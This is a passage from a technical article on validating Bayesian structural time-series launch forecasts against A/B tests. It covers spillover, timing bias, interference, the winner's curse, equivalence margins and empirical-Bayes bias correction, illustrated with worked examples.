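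A large enough spillover hides the effect completely. If the new page raised orders by 7.5% on the sister site as well as in the home market, the sister site would gain 165 orders, the forecast would rise by 330, and the estimated effect would be zero.

The pre-period fit can't reveal spillover into the control series, because the spillover begins only at the launch. Analysts have to use their knowledge of the business to rule it out. Brodersen and colleagues used searches related to an advertiser's whole industry as controls, reasoning that one advertiser is unlikely to move them. *Post Launch Evaluation of Policies in a High-Dimensional Setting* (Nassiri, Bayati and Cooprider, 2025) builds forecasts for Amazon from untreated units, leaving out those strongly connected to the treated ones. Such precautions can make the forecast less accurate, since the series most closely tied to the metric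 are often its best predictors.

### Other events and shifting relationships

A control series corrects for an outside event only if the event affects both series in their usual proportion. Suppose the shop loses 200 orders to a postal strike in November. If the sister site loses 100, the forecast falls by 200 and the estimated effect is still right. If the sister site uses other carriers and loses only 20, the forecast falls by just 40, and the estimated effect is 170 orders, which is 160 too low. If an event helps the home market more than the controls suggest, the estimate is too high.

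The same problem is worse without control series. Cho (2026), in *Let Time Tell*, studies forecasts made only from a series' own history and considers a new influence after the launch the main threat to them. A factor that stayed constant throughout the pre-period becomes part of the normal pattern, so the data can't show how the series responds when that factor changes. Cho's example is handgun purchases after *Heller*, the Supreme Court decision on Washington, D.C.'s handgun ban. Anxiety about gun restrictions after a later election could also have affected purchases. Such breaks become more likely as the post-period lengthens, so Cho trusts estimates over short windows more.

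The relationship between two series can shift without any dramatic event. Suppose orders in the home market slowly fall relative to those on the sister site, and the ratio between them drops from 2 to 1.95. With 2,200 orders on the sister site, the true counterfactual is 4,290, but the model still forecasts 4,400. The estimated effect is 110 too low, so a 2.5% change in the ratio has made the estimate miss a third of the effect. If the ratio had risen instead, the estimate would have been too high.

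A relationship can also become more erratic without shifting in one direction. Brodersen and colleagues simulated this by tripling the standard deviation of the daily changes in the regression coefficients 90 days into a campaign, and the estimates became considerably less reliable. The resulting error is as likely to raise the estimated effect as to lower it, but a model fitted to the calmer period will give intervals that are too narrow.

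### Launches timed to a good or bad month

Companies rarely choose a launch date at random. Schaffe-Odeleye and colleagues call time a confounder because the history of a series influences both the decision to intervene and its later values.

Suppose the shop normally gets 143 orders a day, but a temporary problem holds orders at 133 a day for four weeks, and the team launches the new page in response. Orders would have recovered anyway. Take the earlier local-level model, with one-day noise of 10 orders and a drift of 1 order a day, and suppose that no control series shares the slump. Data from the slump get about 94% of the weight in the estimated level, so the model forecasts about 134 orders a day. Over the next four weeks, the forecast is too low by a total of about 260 orders, and the analyst credits all 260 to the new page.

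Letting the level drift less reduces this error. At a drift of 0.2 orders a day, which is CausalImpact's default guess for this shop, the slump gets about 43% of the weight and the error is about 120 orders. But if the slump was the start of a lasting decline, a level with so little drift forecasts a recovery that would not have happened, and the estimated effect is too low. The model cannot distinguish a temporary slump from a lasting decline using only four weeks of poor sales.

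Conversely, when a launch follows an unusually good month, the forecast is too high and the estimated effect too low. Managers may also time a launch for a month they *expect* to be good, for instance because a television campaign is about to start. The forecast is then too low, unless the seasonal pattern or the controls already account for the extra demand.

The choice of market can also bias the estimate. Brodersen and colleagues say that counterfactual forecasting avoids the usual selection problems if we can assume the treated market was chosen at random. A company that launches first in the country where it expects the fastest growth violates this assumption and will tend to overestimate the effect.

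Customers can also react before the launch. If the shop announces a better checkout for next week and 50 people postpone their orders, order counts are too low in the last days of the pre-period and too high in the first days of the post-period. Both distortions raise the estimated effect. Cho therefore assumes that nobody acts on the change in advance, and uses placebo checks on the pre-period to look for such drift.

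### Shrunken coefficients

Even when every causal assumption holds, the model may respond too weakly to its controls, because the prior pulls their coefficients towards zero. Suppose the true coefficient of a control series is 1 and the model keeps 80% of it. If the control rises by 10 after the launch, the counterfactual rises by 10 but the forecast by only 8. The forecast is 2 too low and the estimated effect 2 too high. In general, if the model keeps a share $k$ of the coefficient and the control moves by $\Delta x$ from its pre-period average,

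$$\text{error in the estimated effect} = (1-k)\,\beta\,\Delta x.$$

With a positive coefficient, the estimated effect is too high when the control rises and too low when it falls. In the pre-period the control fluctuates around its own average, so these errors cancel out and the model looks unbiased. They stop cancelling out once the control moves to a new level and stays there, as the sister site does before Christmas. If the model shrank the coefficient from 2 to 1.6, the forecast would be 80 orders too low and the estimated effect would be 410.

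The standard prior shrinks coefficients much less than that. With a single control, measured from its pre-period mean, the formula that Brodersen and colleagues give for the posterior mean of the coefficient reduces to

$$\tilde\beta = \frac{n}{n+g}\,\hat\beta,$$

where $\hat\beta$ is the ordinary regression estimate after subtracting the other parts of the model, $n$ is the number of days in the pre-period, and $g$ is the weight of the prior in days. With 70 days and the paper's default of $g = 1$, the model keeps 98.6% of the coefficient, and the shop's error is about 6 orders.

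Choosing among controls can shrink coefficients more heavily. If a series appears in only 80% of the simulations and no similar series replaces it in the rest, its average coefficient is 80% of what it should be. Noise in a control also shrinks its coefficient. Suppose a fifth of the daily variance in the sister site's orders is chance and the rest reflects demand that both markets share. A regression on those orders then recovers only 80% of the true relationship with demand. The smaller coefficient is right for a one-day blip but too small for a rise in demand that lasts all month. Forecasting methods that accept bias to reduce variance, such as the lasso, can have the same problem, and Nassiri and colleagues measured such a bias against A/B tests at Amazon.

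### Interference between users

Another part of the gap would remain even if both estimates were perfect. When a company launches a change to all users, the forecast measures the total effect, including any effects users have on one another, while an A/B test measures only the difference between two groups that share the same marketplace or network.

Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, use a simple model of this. In slightly different notation, the outcome for seller $i$ is

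$$Y_i = a_i + dZ_i + h\rho_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $Z_i$ is 1 if the seller has the change and 0 otherwise, and $\rho_i$ is the share of the seller's competitors who have it. The direct effect is $d$ and the indirect effect is $h$. If a coin flip decides for each seller, about half of everyone's competitors have the change, whichever group the seller is in. The indirect effect is then the same in both groups and drops out of the comparison, so the test estimates $d$. A full launch takes both $Z_i$ and $\rho_i$ from 0 to 1, and its effect is $d + h$.

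A badge that makes a holiday listing stand out might bring a seller 5 extra bookings, 4 of them from competitors. The A/B test would then show 5 extra bookings per seller, while the full launch would produce only 1. A forecast that correctly put the launch effect at 1 would appear 80% too low when compared with the test.

In a marketplace, the direct and indirect effects usually have opposite signs because sellers compete for the same buyers, so the test exaggerates the effect of a launch. In a social network, they often have the same sign. A feature that makes people post more may also lead their friends to post more, including those in the control group, so the test understates the effect of a full launch. In the Netflix test of capped video streams, the comparison even gave the wrong sign.

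Holtz and colleagues measured interference directly in an experiment on 2.6 million Airbnb listings from 16 to 21 March 2019. They raised the fee that guests pay on some listings and lowered it on the others. They first grouped the listings into clusters of up to 1,000, based on which ones people looked at in the same search session. In a random quarter of the clusters, they assigned fees listing by listing. In the rest, they gave every listing in a cluster the same fee, so that a guest comparing similar places would mostly see one fee level.

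The higher fee reduced bookings by an estimated 0.345 per listing when listings were assigned individually, and by 0.277 when whole clusters were assigned together. The difference of 0.068 is 19.76% of the larger estimate, plus or minus 9.06 percentage points.

| Listings | Effect with cluster assignment | Further effect with individual assignment | Share due to interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.277 | −0.068 | 19.76% (±9.06) |
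| Areas with more demand per available night | −0.433 | −0.059 | 12.05% (±11.55) |
| Areas with less demand per available night | −0.140 | −0.056 | 28.65% (±14.91) |

The likely reason is that guests who saw both fee levels side by side moved to the cheaper listings, which they could not do if all fees rose. Imitation among hosts is a less likely cause, since only 21.3% of them had looked at another listing in their area during the previous month. Interference should matter less where nearly everything gets booked. The last two rows are consistent with this, but the difference between them is not statistically significant.

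The 20% overstatement is a lower bound for this experiment, because guests also compare listings across clusters. Holtz and colleagues cite earlier studies that estimated overstatements of up to 100% in marketplace experiments. If Airbnb had made such a fee change everywhere and an analyst had forecast total bookings accurately, the estimate would have been at least a fifth smaller than an ordinary A/B test's and nearer the launch effect.

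Assigning whole groups makes the test more like the launch, but it makes the estimate less precise. *Experimental Design with Host Networks* (2026), a paper from Airbnb, describes the same trade-off for product launches among hosts who work together.

### Different dates, adoption and users

An A/B test measures the average effect over the dates on which it ran. Novelty can make that effect larger than the lasting one. Suppose a redesigned page raises orders by 10% in its first week and 8% in its second, while people are curious, and by 5% in every week after that. A two-week test would show a 9% gain, but the average gain over the first twelve weeks of a launch would be 5.7%. When people need time to learn a change, the test can instead understate the lasting effect. If a new menu lowers orders by 2% in the first week, has no effect in the second and raises them by 3% in every week after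 that, the test would show a 1% loss, but the twelve-week average would be a 2.3% gain.

The forecast and the A/B test can give different answers when they cover different dates. In the advertising campaign that Brodersen and colleagues analysed, the daily effect peaked about three weeks in and faded about a week after the campaign ended, so a test of the first two weeks would have missed the peak.

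After a launch, some companies keep a small group of users, known as a holdout, on the old version to see whether the benefit lasts. Nassiri and colleagues warn that holdouts are expensive, are often too small to give precise results, and become less reliable over time as other changes affect the two groups. When a two-week test and a twelve-week forecast disagree, either may be right for the period it covers.

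The answers can also differ when only some people have adopted the change. Suppose a test among people who have installed the new version of an app finds 5% more orders. If people who have updated would normally place only 40% of orders in the four weeks after release, total orders rise by 2%. The test correctly gives 5% for people who have updated, and the forecast correctly gives 2% for all orders.

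Tests of optional features have a similar gap, because many people in the treatment group never use the feature. The Airbnb paper on host networks encourages a random group to adopt and uses that encouragement to estimate the effect of adoption. In the simplest case, if encouragement raises adoption from 10% to 30% and bookings by 1%, the effect among the hosts it persuaded is 1% divided by 0.2, or 5%. This is not an estimate for hosts who would have adopted anyway or those who never will, and a launch without the encouragement may have a different mix of adopters.

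Finally, the test may cover only a small part of the business. Berezovsky (2025), in *Causal Inference Methods for Bridging Experiments and Strategic Impact*, recounts a talk by Wenjing Zheng of the games platform Roblox, whose teams test changes to separate parts of the product, such as the homepage and notifications. A notification that raises time spent by 1% has little effect on the whole platform if few people receive it. Berezovsky mentions a real 10% lift in transactions that appeared as a 0.01% rise in annual recurring revenue. If reach alone explained the difference, the test would have covered a thousandth of the revenue. A 0.01% rise in the shop's four-week total is less than half an order, which no forecast could detect.

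Even on the same page, an A/B test and a longer launch can reach different users. Almost everyone who visits daily will enter a two-week test, but many occasional customers will not. If the new page mainly helps occasional customers, who may have forgotten how the old one worked, the test will understate the effect of a longer launch.

### Errors in the A/B test

The last part of the gap comes from error in the A/B test itself, some of which is due to chance. The shop's A/B test was compatible with lifts from about 1% to 14%, so a forecast of 4% does not contradict its estimate of 7.5%. Properly judging whether the two agree requires a statistical test that accounts for the uncertainty in both.

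The test can also be wrong in ways that its confidence interval does not cover. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* warns that data-quality problems and biases in design or interpretation can lead to incorrect conclusions. Suppose the tracking code on the shop's new page fails to record 2% of orders. The measured order rate falls from 4.3% to 4.21%, and the lift from 7.5% to about 5.4%. Adding users would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure. The forecast may be closer to the truth if it uses orders from the payment system, which records them all.

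### Why winners look better than they are

Even an A/B test run without faults can overstate the effect of a change if the company launched the change because the test result was good. Some changes pass the launch threshold through luck, while those that miss it through bad luck are not launched. The average estimate among launched changes is therefore too high, a bias known as the winner's curse.

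Kessler, in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, derives its size for launches at Amazon. If a change has a true effect $\Delta$, its test has a standard error $\sigma$, and the company launches when the estimate exceeds $c$, the average overestimate among launches is

$$\sigma\,\frac{\phi(z)}{1-\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{c-\Delta}{\sigma},$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ the area to its left. Suppose the true lift is 1%, the standard error is 1 point and the company launches above 1.96%. Only 17% of such changes pass, and those that do have an average estimate of 2.5%, two and a half times the truth. If the true lift is 3%, most changes pass and their average estimate is 3.3%.

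*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that the bias persists even with infinitely many experiments if each has a limited sample, and that it is worse where the signal is weak, as it usually is in digital products. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several definitions of the winner's curse. The relevant definition for checking a forecast is the gap between the estimate for the selected version and that version's true effect.

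Kessler estimated how much this matters for Amazon's tests in 2023. Kessler's method combines each result with the typical effect across tests and gives noisy results less weight. The adjusted total for launched features was 41.3% of the simple sum, with an interval from 39.3% to 43.4%. Kessler had no second measurement to compare this figure with, so it depends on the assumed distribution of true effects.

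*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) used 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with the same change on a later sample. The original estimates differed from the repeat results by 1.280 thousandths on average. Pulling all estimates towards zero by a common rule reduced this error to 1.121, and a rule that left large effects closer to intact reduced it to 1.012, 21% below the original. The repeats are noisy too, so even perfect estimates would not have matched them exactly.

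A company that checks BSTS against its past launches is comparing it only with features that won their A/B tests. If ten launched features each have a true lift of 1% and an average test estimate of 2.5%, the test estimates add up to about 25%, while the true total is about 10%. A forecast of 11% for all ten together looks wrong against the tests, but it is much closer to the true effect of the launches. The forecast uses data from after the launches, so it isn't inflated by the luck that helped the features through their tests. It also includes any interaction between the features, which Kessler's sum leaves out and which can make their combined effect larger or smaller than their separate effects suggest.

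But a forecast estimate below the test's does not prove that the test result was inflated. Spillover onto a control series with a positive coefficient produces the same pattern, and so does a rival's sale in the launch month. A second A/B test of the launched change can help separate these explanations, because the company did not choose the change based on the new result. Mudd and colleagues consider such repeats too expensive to run on a large scale.

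## How to set up a fair comparison and measure agreement

A company can check BSTS against past A/B tests by setting each test's control group aside, estimating the effect with BSTS, and comparing that estimate with the test's result. Researchers call this a within-study comparison. The economist Robert LaLonde introduced it in 1986, when he compared the treated group from a randomised trial of job training with people from national surveys instead of the trial's own control group. *Designs of Empirical Evaluations of Nonexperimental Methods in Field Settings* (Wong and Steiner, 2018) lists interrupted time series among the methods that this design can evaluate.

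### Preparing the comparison

Baicker and Svoronos (2019), in *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design*, set out the usual steps. Adapted to a BSTS model, they look like this:

1. List the A/B tests by a written rule before anyone runs a forecast, for example every checkout test of the past two years that lasted at least two weeks. Keep the tests of changes that the company rejected, because a list of launched changes alone would bring in the winner's curse.
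2. Remove the control arm's results from the data that the forecaster receives. Ideally, different people analyse the test and the forecast, and neither knows the other's result.
3. Write down the control series, the length of the pre-period, the seasonal pattern and the priors.
4. Make sure that the forecast covers the same users, dates and metric as the test.
5. Run the forecast, then reveal the control arm and calculate the gap between the two estimates.

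The model has to be fixed early because an analyst who can see the right answer can often find a model that reproduces it. Studies of LaLonde's data show this risk. LaLonde found large gaps between the survey-based estimates and the trial's result. Dehejia and Wahba later came much closer by matching similar people, but Smith and Todd found that this success depended heavily on which characteristics and which people the analyst included.

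Weidmann and Miratrix (2019), in *Lurking inferential monsters?*, followed most of these rules when they compared 14 trials in English primary schools with matched schools outside the trials. They included every archived trial whose pupils had later sat the national tests, except two that they could not link to school records. They tried several methods on a trial of chess lessons, chose one, and applied it to all 14. However, they kept the chess trial in the final results, and a stricter design would drop any test used to choose the model.

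Hiding the control arm takes some care. If the shop used its total orders as a control series, the forecast would draw on the group it is meant to replace, because that total includes orders from the control arm.

The model also needs the treated arm's orders from before the test, when users had not yet been assigned to arms. Experiment software often assigns users by applying a fixed formula to their account numbers, so the analyst can apply the same formula to older data and add up the daily orders of all accounts that belong to the treated arm. The total should include accounts that did not visit during the test. People who visited during the test were all active in those weeks, but some were not active earlier, so their combined orders would rise at the start of the test even if the new page had no effect. The control arm's orders would rise in the same way, so the A/B test would still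 be right, but the forecast would be too low.

Optional features need a further check. *Replicating Experimental Impact Estimates With Nonexperimental Methods* points out that a non-experimental estimate covers everyone who received the treatment, not only those who complied with their assignment. The simplest solution is to measure the effect of *assignment* in both the forecast and the test, including every account in the treated arm whether or not its owner used the feature.

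### Why the treated arm cancels out

Let $\bar Y_T$ and $\bar Y_C$ be the observed averages in the treated and control arms, and $\hat Y_0$ the forecast of what the treated arm would have averaged without the change. The two estimates are

$$\hat\tau_A = \bar Y_T - \bar Y_C \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat\tau_F = \bar Y_T - \hat Y_0,$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$\hat\tau_F - \hat\tau_A = \bar Y_C - \hat Y_0.$$

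The gap between the two estimates doesn't depend on the treated arm's results. Suppose users in the treated arm place 46 orders per 1,000 users, those in the control arm place 44, and the model forecasts 42 without the new page. The A/B test then gives an effect of 2, and the forecast gives 4. The gap of 2 is the control arm's 44 minus the forecast's 42. If the new page had doubled orders to 88, the estimates would have been 44 and 46, and the gap would still have been 2. The comparison therefore tests only the forecast, so a test of a useless change is as informative as a test of a very successful one.

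Weidmann and Miratrix derive the same identity for schools, and the Amazon results match it closely. In one of the tests that Nassiri and colleagues used, the A/B estimate was 0.17 and the forecast-based estimate was 0.31, a gap of 0.14. When they compared the hidden control arm with the forecast directly, the difference was 0.15.

Baicker and Svoronos apply the identity to the crudest forecast, in which the average from before the change continues. The gap is then the control arm's change over time, such as a rise in orders before Christmas.

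The identity holds for differences but not for lifts, because each method divides by its own counterfactual. In the example, the lifts are 4.5% and 9.5%, which are 5 percentage points apart. With the page that doubled orders, they would be 100% and 109.5%, almost 10 points apart, even though the forecast is no worse. To compare percentages, an analyst should divide both effects by the control arm's average.

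Treating the gap as forecast error also assumes that the change does not affect the control arm. Interference between users alters the gap, so tests with little contact between users are better for checking forecasts.

### Why overlapping intervals do not show agreement

Suppose the A/B estimate of 2.0 extra orders per 1,000 users has a standard error of 0.5 and the forecast-based estimate of 4.0 has a standard error of 1.5. The 95% intervals run from 1.0 to 3.0 and from 1.1 to 6.9, so they overlap almost as much as they can. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is

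$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 1.58,$$

and its 95% interval is $2.0 \pm 1.96 \times 1.58$, or about $-1.1$ to 5.1. The data are compatible with an unbiased forecast and also with one that overstates the effect by 5 orders, more than twice the effect itself.

Judging agreement by whether intervals overlap favours imprecise forecasts, since a wide enough interval will overlap with any test result. Intervals can also overlap when the estimates differ significantly. For example, estimates of 0 and 3, each with a standard error of 1, have overlapping intervals, but the interval for their difference runs from 0.2 to 5.8 and excludes zero. Baicker and Svoronos note that Fretheim and colleagues used overlap when they compared interrupted time series with randomised trials of nine health-care interventions and found agreement in all but one.

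Testing whether the gap between the two estimates differs significantly from zero corrects the arithmetic, but a non-significant result doesn't show that they agree. In *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data*, Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues (2025) distinguish falsification tests, which are used to find evidence of bias, from equivalence tests, which are used to find evidence that any bias is small. An estimate may pass a falsification test only because there was too little data to detect its bias.

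### Equivalence margins

An equivalence test needs a margin, the largest gap the company is willing to ignore. The analyst assumes that the true gap is at least that large in either direction and checks whether the data rule this out. At the usual 5% level, the forecast passes if the whole 90% interval for the gap lies inside the margin. If the shop accepts a gap of up to 1 order per 1,000 users, the forecast in the example fails, because the interval runs from $-0.6$ to 4.6.

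Steiner and Wong (2018), in *Assessing Correspondence Between Experimental and Nonexperimental Estimates in Within-Study Comparisons*, recommend running this test alongside the ordinary test for a difference. Yeaton and Velasquez (2022), in *Using Correspondence Tests to Assess Replicability of Open Science Collaboration Results*, describe the four possible outcomes:

| | Gap is demonstrably within the margin | Gap may exceed the margin |
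|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | The estimates correspond | Indeterminate |
| Significant difference | The difference is trivial | The estimates differ |

Yeaton and Velasquez tested psychology experiments and their replications for both difference and equivalence. Of 16 pairs that showed no significant difference, 7 failed the equivalence test. A check for significant differences alone would have counted those 7 as agreements.

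Baicker and Svoronos use a similar grid, but they compare the margin with the estimated gap and ignore its interval. With a gap of 0.3 and a standard error of 1.58, they would call the two methods "concordant". Under the equivalence test, the same case would be indeterminate, because the 90% interval runs from $-2.3$ to 2.9. The equivalence test is right here, since a comparison this noisy could easily produce a small gap by chance.

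Baicker and Svoronos suggest choosing the margin by asking whether a product change with an effect as large as the gap would count as a success. If the shop would launch a page that brought in 1 extra order per 1,000 users, an error of that size is too large to ignore. The analyst should set the margin before seeing the results. Yeaton and Velasquez first considered margins of 0.10 and 0.20 standard deviations, but widened them to 0.25 and 0.50 after a preliminary analysis, partly so that more than a few pairs could pass. They also found that the margin affected the results far more than the significance level did.

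Many A/B tests are too small to show agreement within a useful margin. If the forecast-based estimate had no error and the A/B test had a standard error of 0.5, the pair would pass with a margin of 1 only 28% of the time. To pass 80% of the time, the standard error would have to fall to about 0.34, which takes more than twice as many users.

Fawkes and colleagues prove that no equivalence test, however large, can validate a forecast for every kind of user unless the analyst assumes that the bias changes smoothly from one kind of user to the next. Without that assumption, the method could be badly wrong for a group so small that hardly anyone in the experiment belongs to it. This problem doesn't arise when the test is of a single average effect.

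### When both estimates use the same data

The standard error of 1.58 assumed independent errors, but both estimates use the treated arm. If its members happen to order more than usual during the test, both estimates rise by the same amount and the gap doesn't change. The general formula subtracts this shared part:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\tau_F - \hat\tau_A) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat\tau_F) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat\tau_A) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\tau_F, \hat\tau_A).$$

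With arms of equal size, the treated arm accounts for half of the A/B test's variance of 0.25. If chance differences between the arms arise only during the test, the covariance is 0.125. The variance of the gap is then $2.25 + 0.25 - 0.25 = 2.25$, and its standard error is 1.50, the same as the forecast's standard error. The two match because the arms are interchangeable, so the control arm is as hard to forecast as the treated arm.

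The correction is small here because the forecast is imprecise. If both estimates had a standard error of 0.5, the independent formula would give 0.71 instead of the correct 0.50, and the analyst could easily miss a real bias. However, the independent formula is right if the arms already differed before the test, for instance because one happened to contain more heavy buyers. The forecast would then account for that difference through the pre-period data, while the simple A/B comparison would still include it as an error.

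Baicker and Svoronos estimate the standard error by bootstrapping. They draw separate random samples from the trial data and the time-series data, calculate the gap between the two estimates, and repeat this 1,000 times. The standard deviation of those gaps is the standard error. Because the samples are drawn separately, this procedure ignores the covariance that arises from the shared treated group. Wong, Steiner and Miller-Bains (2015), in *Methods for Assessing Correspondence in Non-Experimental and Benchmark Results*, describe bootstrapped standard errors that account for this covariance where appropriate, but they see serious weaknesses in ordinary significance tests of the gap and propose equivalence tests instead. An analyst can account for the covariance by drawing users once per round and calculating both estimates from the same draw. With BSTS, resampling users is not enough, because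 an event such as a postal strike affects every draw. The analyst also has to use the model's simulated counterfactuals, which include uncertainty about the demand that all users share.

### Measuring agreement across several tests

A company with several pairs of forecast-based and A/B test estimates can measure agreement by comparing their conclusions, such as whether there is an effect, or by measuring the distance between the estimates. Steiner, Sheehan and Wong draw this distinction in *Correspondence Measures for Assessing Replication Success* and show that whether the estimates are judged to agree often depends on the measure chosen. The following eight pairs are invented. Effects are in extra orders per 1,000 users, and the company launches a change if the effect is above 1.0. Each forecast-based estimate has a standard error of 0.6, as does each gap between paired estimates.

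| Test | A/B estimate | Forecast-based estimate | Gap | Same decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 3.4 | +1.3 | Yes |
| B | 0.4 | 1.6 | +1.2 | No |
| C | 3.0 | 2.7 | −0.3 | Yes |
| D | −0.6 | 0.3 | +0.9 | Yes |
| E | 1.5 | 0.8 | −0.7 | No |
| F | 0.2 | 2.5 | +2.3 | No |
| G | −1.2 | −0.9 | +0.3 | Yes |
| H | 1.1 | 2.5 | +1.4 | Yes |

The estimates have the same sign in seven of the eight tests. However, two methods will usually agree on the sign when most effects are positive, and matching signs don't show that the effects are similar in size. Nassiri and colleagues checked the Amazon estimate of 0.31 against an A/B result of 0.17. It passed because the direction and statistical significance matched, but they then corrected the method because the sizes were too far apart.

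The launch decision is the same in only five tests. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, measure disagreement about advertising campaigns in this way. For $K$ tests and a threshold $c$, the share of disagreements is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\mathbb 1\{\hat\tau_{A,k} \le c,\ \hat\tau_{F,k} > c\} + \mathbb 1\{\hat\tau_{A,k} > c,\ \hat\tau_{F,k} \le c\}\Big],$$

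where $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The first term counts false positives (tests B and F) and the second counts false negatives (test E). It is worth reporting them separately, because launching a useless change and dropping a good one can have very different costs. The formula treats the A/B decision as correct, but A/B tests are noisy too. If a change's true effect were exactly at the threshold, two identical A/B tests would disagree half the time.

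Average bias is the mean of the gaps, here +0.8, so the forecasts tend to overstate effects. With only eight pairs, the 95% interval for this mean runs from just below zero to 1.6. A method can have no average bias and still be useless if large errors in both directions cancel out.

The typical size of the error therefore has to be measured separately. The mean absolute gap is 1.05, and the root mean square gap, which gives large errors more weight, is 1.22. Both include random error, and even a perfect method with these standard errors would have a root mean square gap of about 0.6.

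Coverage is how often the forecast's 95% interval contains the A/B estimate. By the identity, this equals how often the control arm's average falls within the forecast interval for the counterfactual. Here the intervals extend 1.18 to either side, and only four of the eight contain the A/B estimate, which suggests that they are much too narrow. Smaller shortfalls are hard to interpret, because even if true coverage were 95%, there would be about an 8% chance that 17 or fewer of 20 intervals contained the A/B estimate.

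The A/B test's own error can also lower this figure. If both estimates have the same standard error and their errors are independent, even a perfectly calibrated 95% forecast interval will contain the A/B estimate only 83% of the time. In that case, a fairer measure is how often the interval for the difference between the two estimates contains zero.

### Using past gaps to correct the next forecast

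A single pair of estimates is often too noisy to detect a bias unless it is very large, so Weidmann and Miratrix study the distribution of bias across many pairs. They assume that each test has its own true bias, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\gamma^2$, and that the observed gap is this bias plus sampling error. The true biases therefore vary less than the observed gaps.

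Wu, Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data*, use the same kind of model to correct new estimates. They learn the bias from studies where the true effect is known to be zero, so that any estimated effect must be error. A past A/B test can do the same job once the analyst has subtracted its result. If $\hat b_k$ is the gap in test $k$ and $\sigma_k$ its standard error, their estimates are

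$$\hat\gamma^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\{(\hat b_k - \bar b)^2 - \sigma_k^2\right\}, \qquad \hat\mu = \frac{\sum_k \hat b_k/(\hat\gamma^2 + \sigma_k^2)}{\sum_k 1/(\hat\gamma^2 + \sigma_k^2)},$$

where $\bar b$ is the plain average of the gaps. For the eight tests, the average squared deviation is 0.84 and the sampling variance is 0.36, which leaves $\hat\gamma^2 = 0.48$. Because all the standard errors are equal, $\hat\mu$ is the plain average of 0.8.

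Now suppose the shop launches a change without an A/B test, and BSTS estimates an effect of 3.0 with a standard error of 0.6. The uncorrected 95% interval runs from 1.8 to 4.2. The correction subtracts $\hat\mu$ from the estimate and adds $\hat\gamma^2$ to its variance, which gives a corrected estimate of 2.2 with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 4.0.

This interval is still too narrow because it treats $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\gamma^2$ as known, when they are estimated from only eight pairs. A standard prediction interval that allows for the small sample runs from $-0.3$ to 4.7, so a result that had looked clearly positive is now compatible with no effect. With more past tests, the analyst would know the average bias more precisely, but the differences between tests would remain.

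An analyst who only widens the interval is assuming that the average bias is zero, and Wu and colleagues argue that there is usually no reason to believe this. A company can't learn the average bias from forecasts for launches that it never tested, however many it collects, because it can't tell a large effect from a large bias.

Wu and colleagues test their correction on a randomised experiment that sent letters urging households near Atlanta to save water. They split the data into 100 parts and kept one as a small experiment. From the others, they made artificial studies in which the households that got the letter differed from those that didn't, and matching studies with a fake letter that had no effect. The estimated effect on water use in the full experiment was $-0.48$. The small experiment alone gave $-1.40$, with an interval from $-4.89$ to 2.08. Adding the corrected studies gave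 $-0.58$, with an interval from $-0.90$ to $-0.27$. The correction worked well, but Wu and colleagues had built the same bias into both sets of studies, which a company can't do with its launches.

The deeper assumption, according to *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026), is that bias has the same distribution in new cases as in old ones. The paper considers this defensible for medical comparisons that use one database, but less safe where study designs differ. A correction the shop derives from two-week checkout tests may suit another checkout change but be badly wrong for a three-month national campaign.

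Gordon and colleagues trained a model on 2,226 advertising experiments at Meta to predict the effects of other campaigns. It explained 87% of the variation in effects for advertisers it already had data on, but 72% for new ones. A model trained only on experiments from 2019 explained 60% of the variation in 2020 effects, compared with 81% for a model trained on other experiments from 2020. These models predict effects and do not correct forecasts, but a correction for BSTS could also lose accuracy over time.

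### What randomly chosen users leave untested

Checking a forecast against an A/B test can't reveal the bias that arises when people choose a change for themselves, because the treated users are a random sample of everyone in the test. Early adopters of a new feature, for example, may already be using the product more each week. A forecast based on their past use could miss some of that growth and so overstate the feature's effect. In an A/B test, randomisation splits such people equally between the two arms.

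The Windows data from Young and Dillon do test this kind of bias. During the same two weeks, Microsoft switched on a feature for a random set of devices, while owners of similar devices could switch it on themselves. After adjusting for measured differences between devices, Young and Dillon estimated from the second group that the feature reduced the targeted outcome by 54%, compared with 43% in the experiment. The two treated groups contain different devices, so their outcomes don't cancel out when the estimates are compared, and the gap can include both selection bias and differences in the feature's effect. A few researchers have randomly assigned people either to a trial or to a group that chooses its own treatment, a design that Weidmann and Miratrix describe as rare.

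Anything unusual about the dates of a test affects both arms, so it shows up in the gap. If the shop starts a test during a temporary slump, the control arm recovers too, and its average rises above the forecast. Svoronos, in *Evaluating Health Interventions Over Time*, suspects that something similar misled a forecast for a randomised health-insurance lottery, where people in both groups had signed up. Most product teams start a test when the software is ready, but they may time a full launch to improve a bad month or take advantage of a good one. Pairs from ordinary test dates therefore contain little of the timing bias that affects launches, and a correction based on them will not remove it.

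Launches that kept a random holdout are closer to the cases where companies need forecasts, because the company chose the date and market for business reasons. The analyst can hide the holdout data, forecast the launched group's average orders without the launch, and compare the forecast with the holdout's average. If the launch followed a slump or happened in a market that was about to grow, the difference between the two will include the resulting forecast error.

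## Tests on periods when nothing changed

Few companies have run enough A/B tests to make many comparisons, but most have months or years of data from before a launch. On a past date when nothing changed, the true effect is zero, so any effect the analysis estimates is forecast error. An analyst can therefore test a BSTS model against a known answer without running an experiment. *An R package for causal inference using Bayesian structural time-series models* suggests running CausalImpact on an imaginary intervention in the pre-period and checking that the forecast and the data roughly agree. A backtest repeats this placebo test on many dates.

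### Running a backtest

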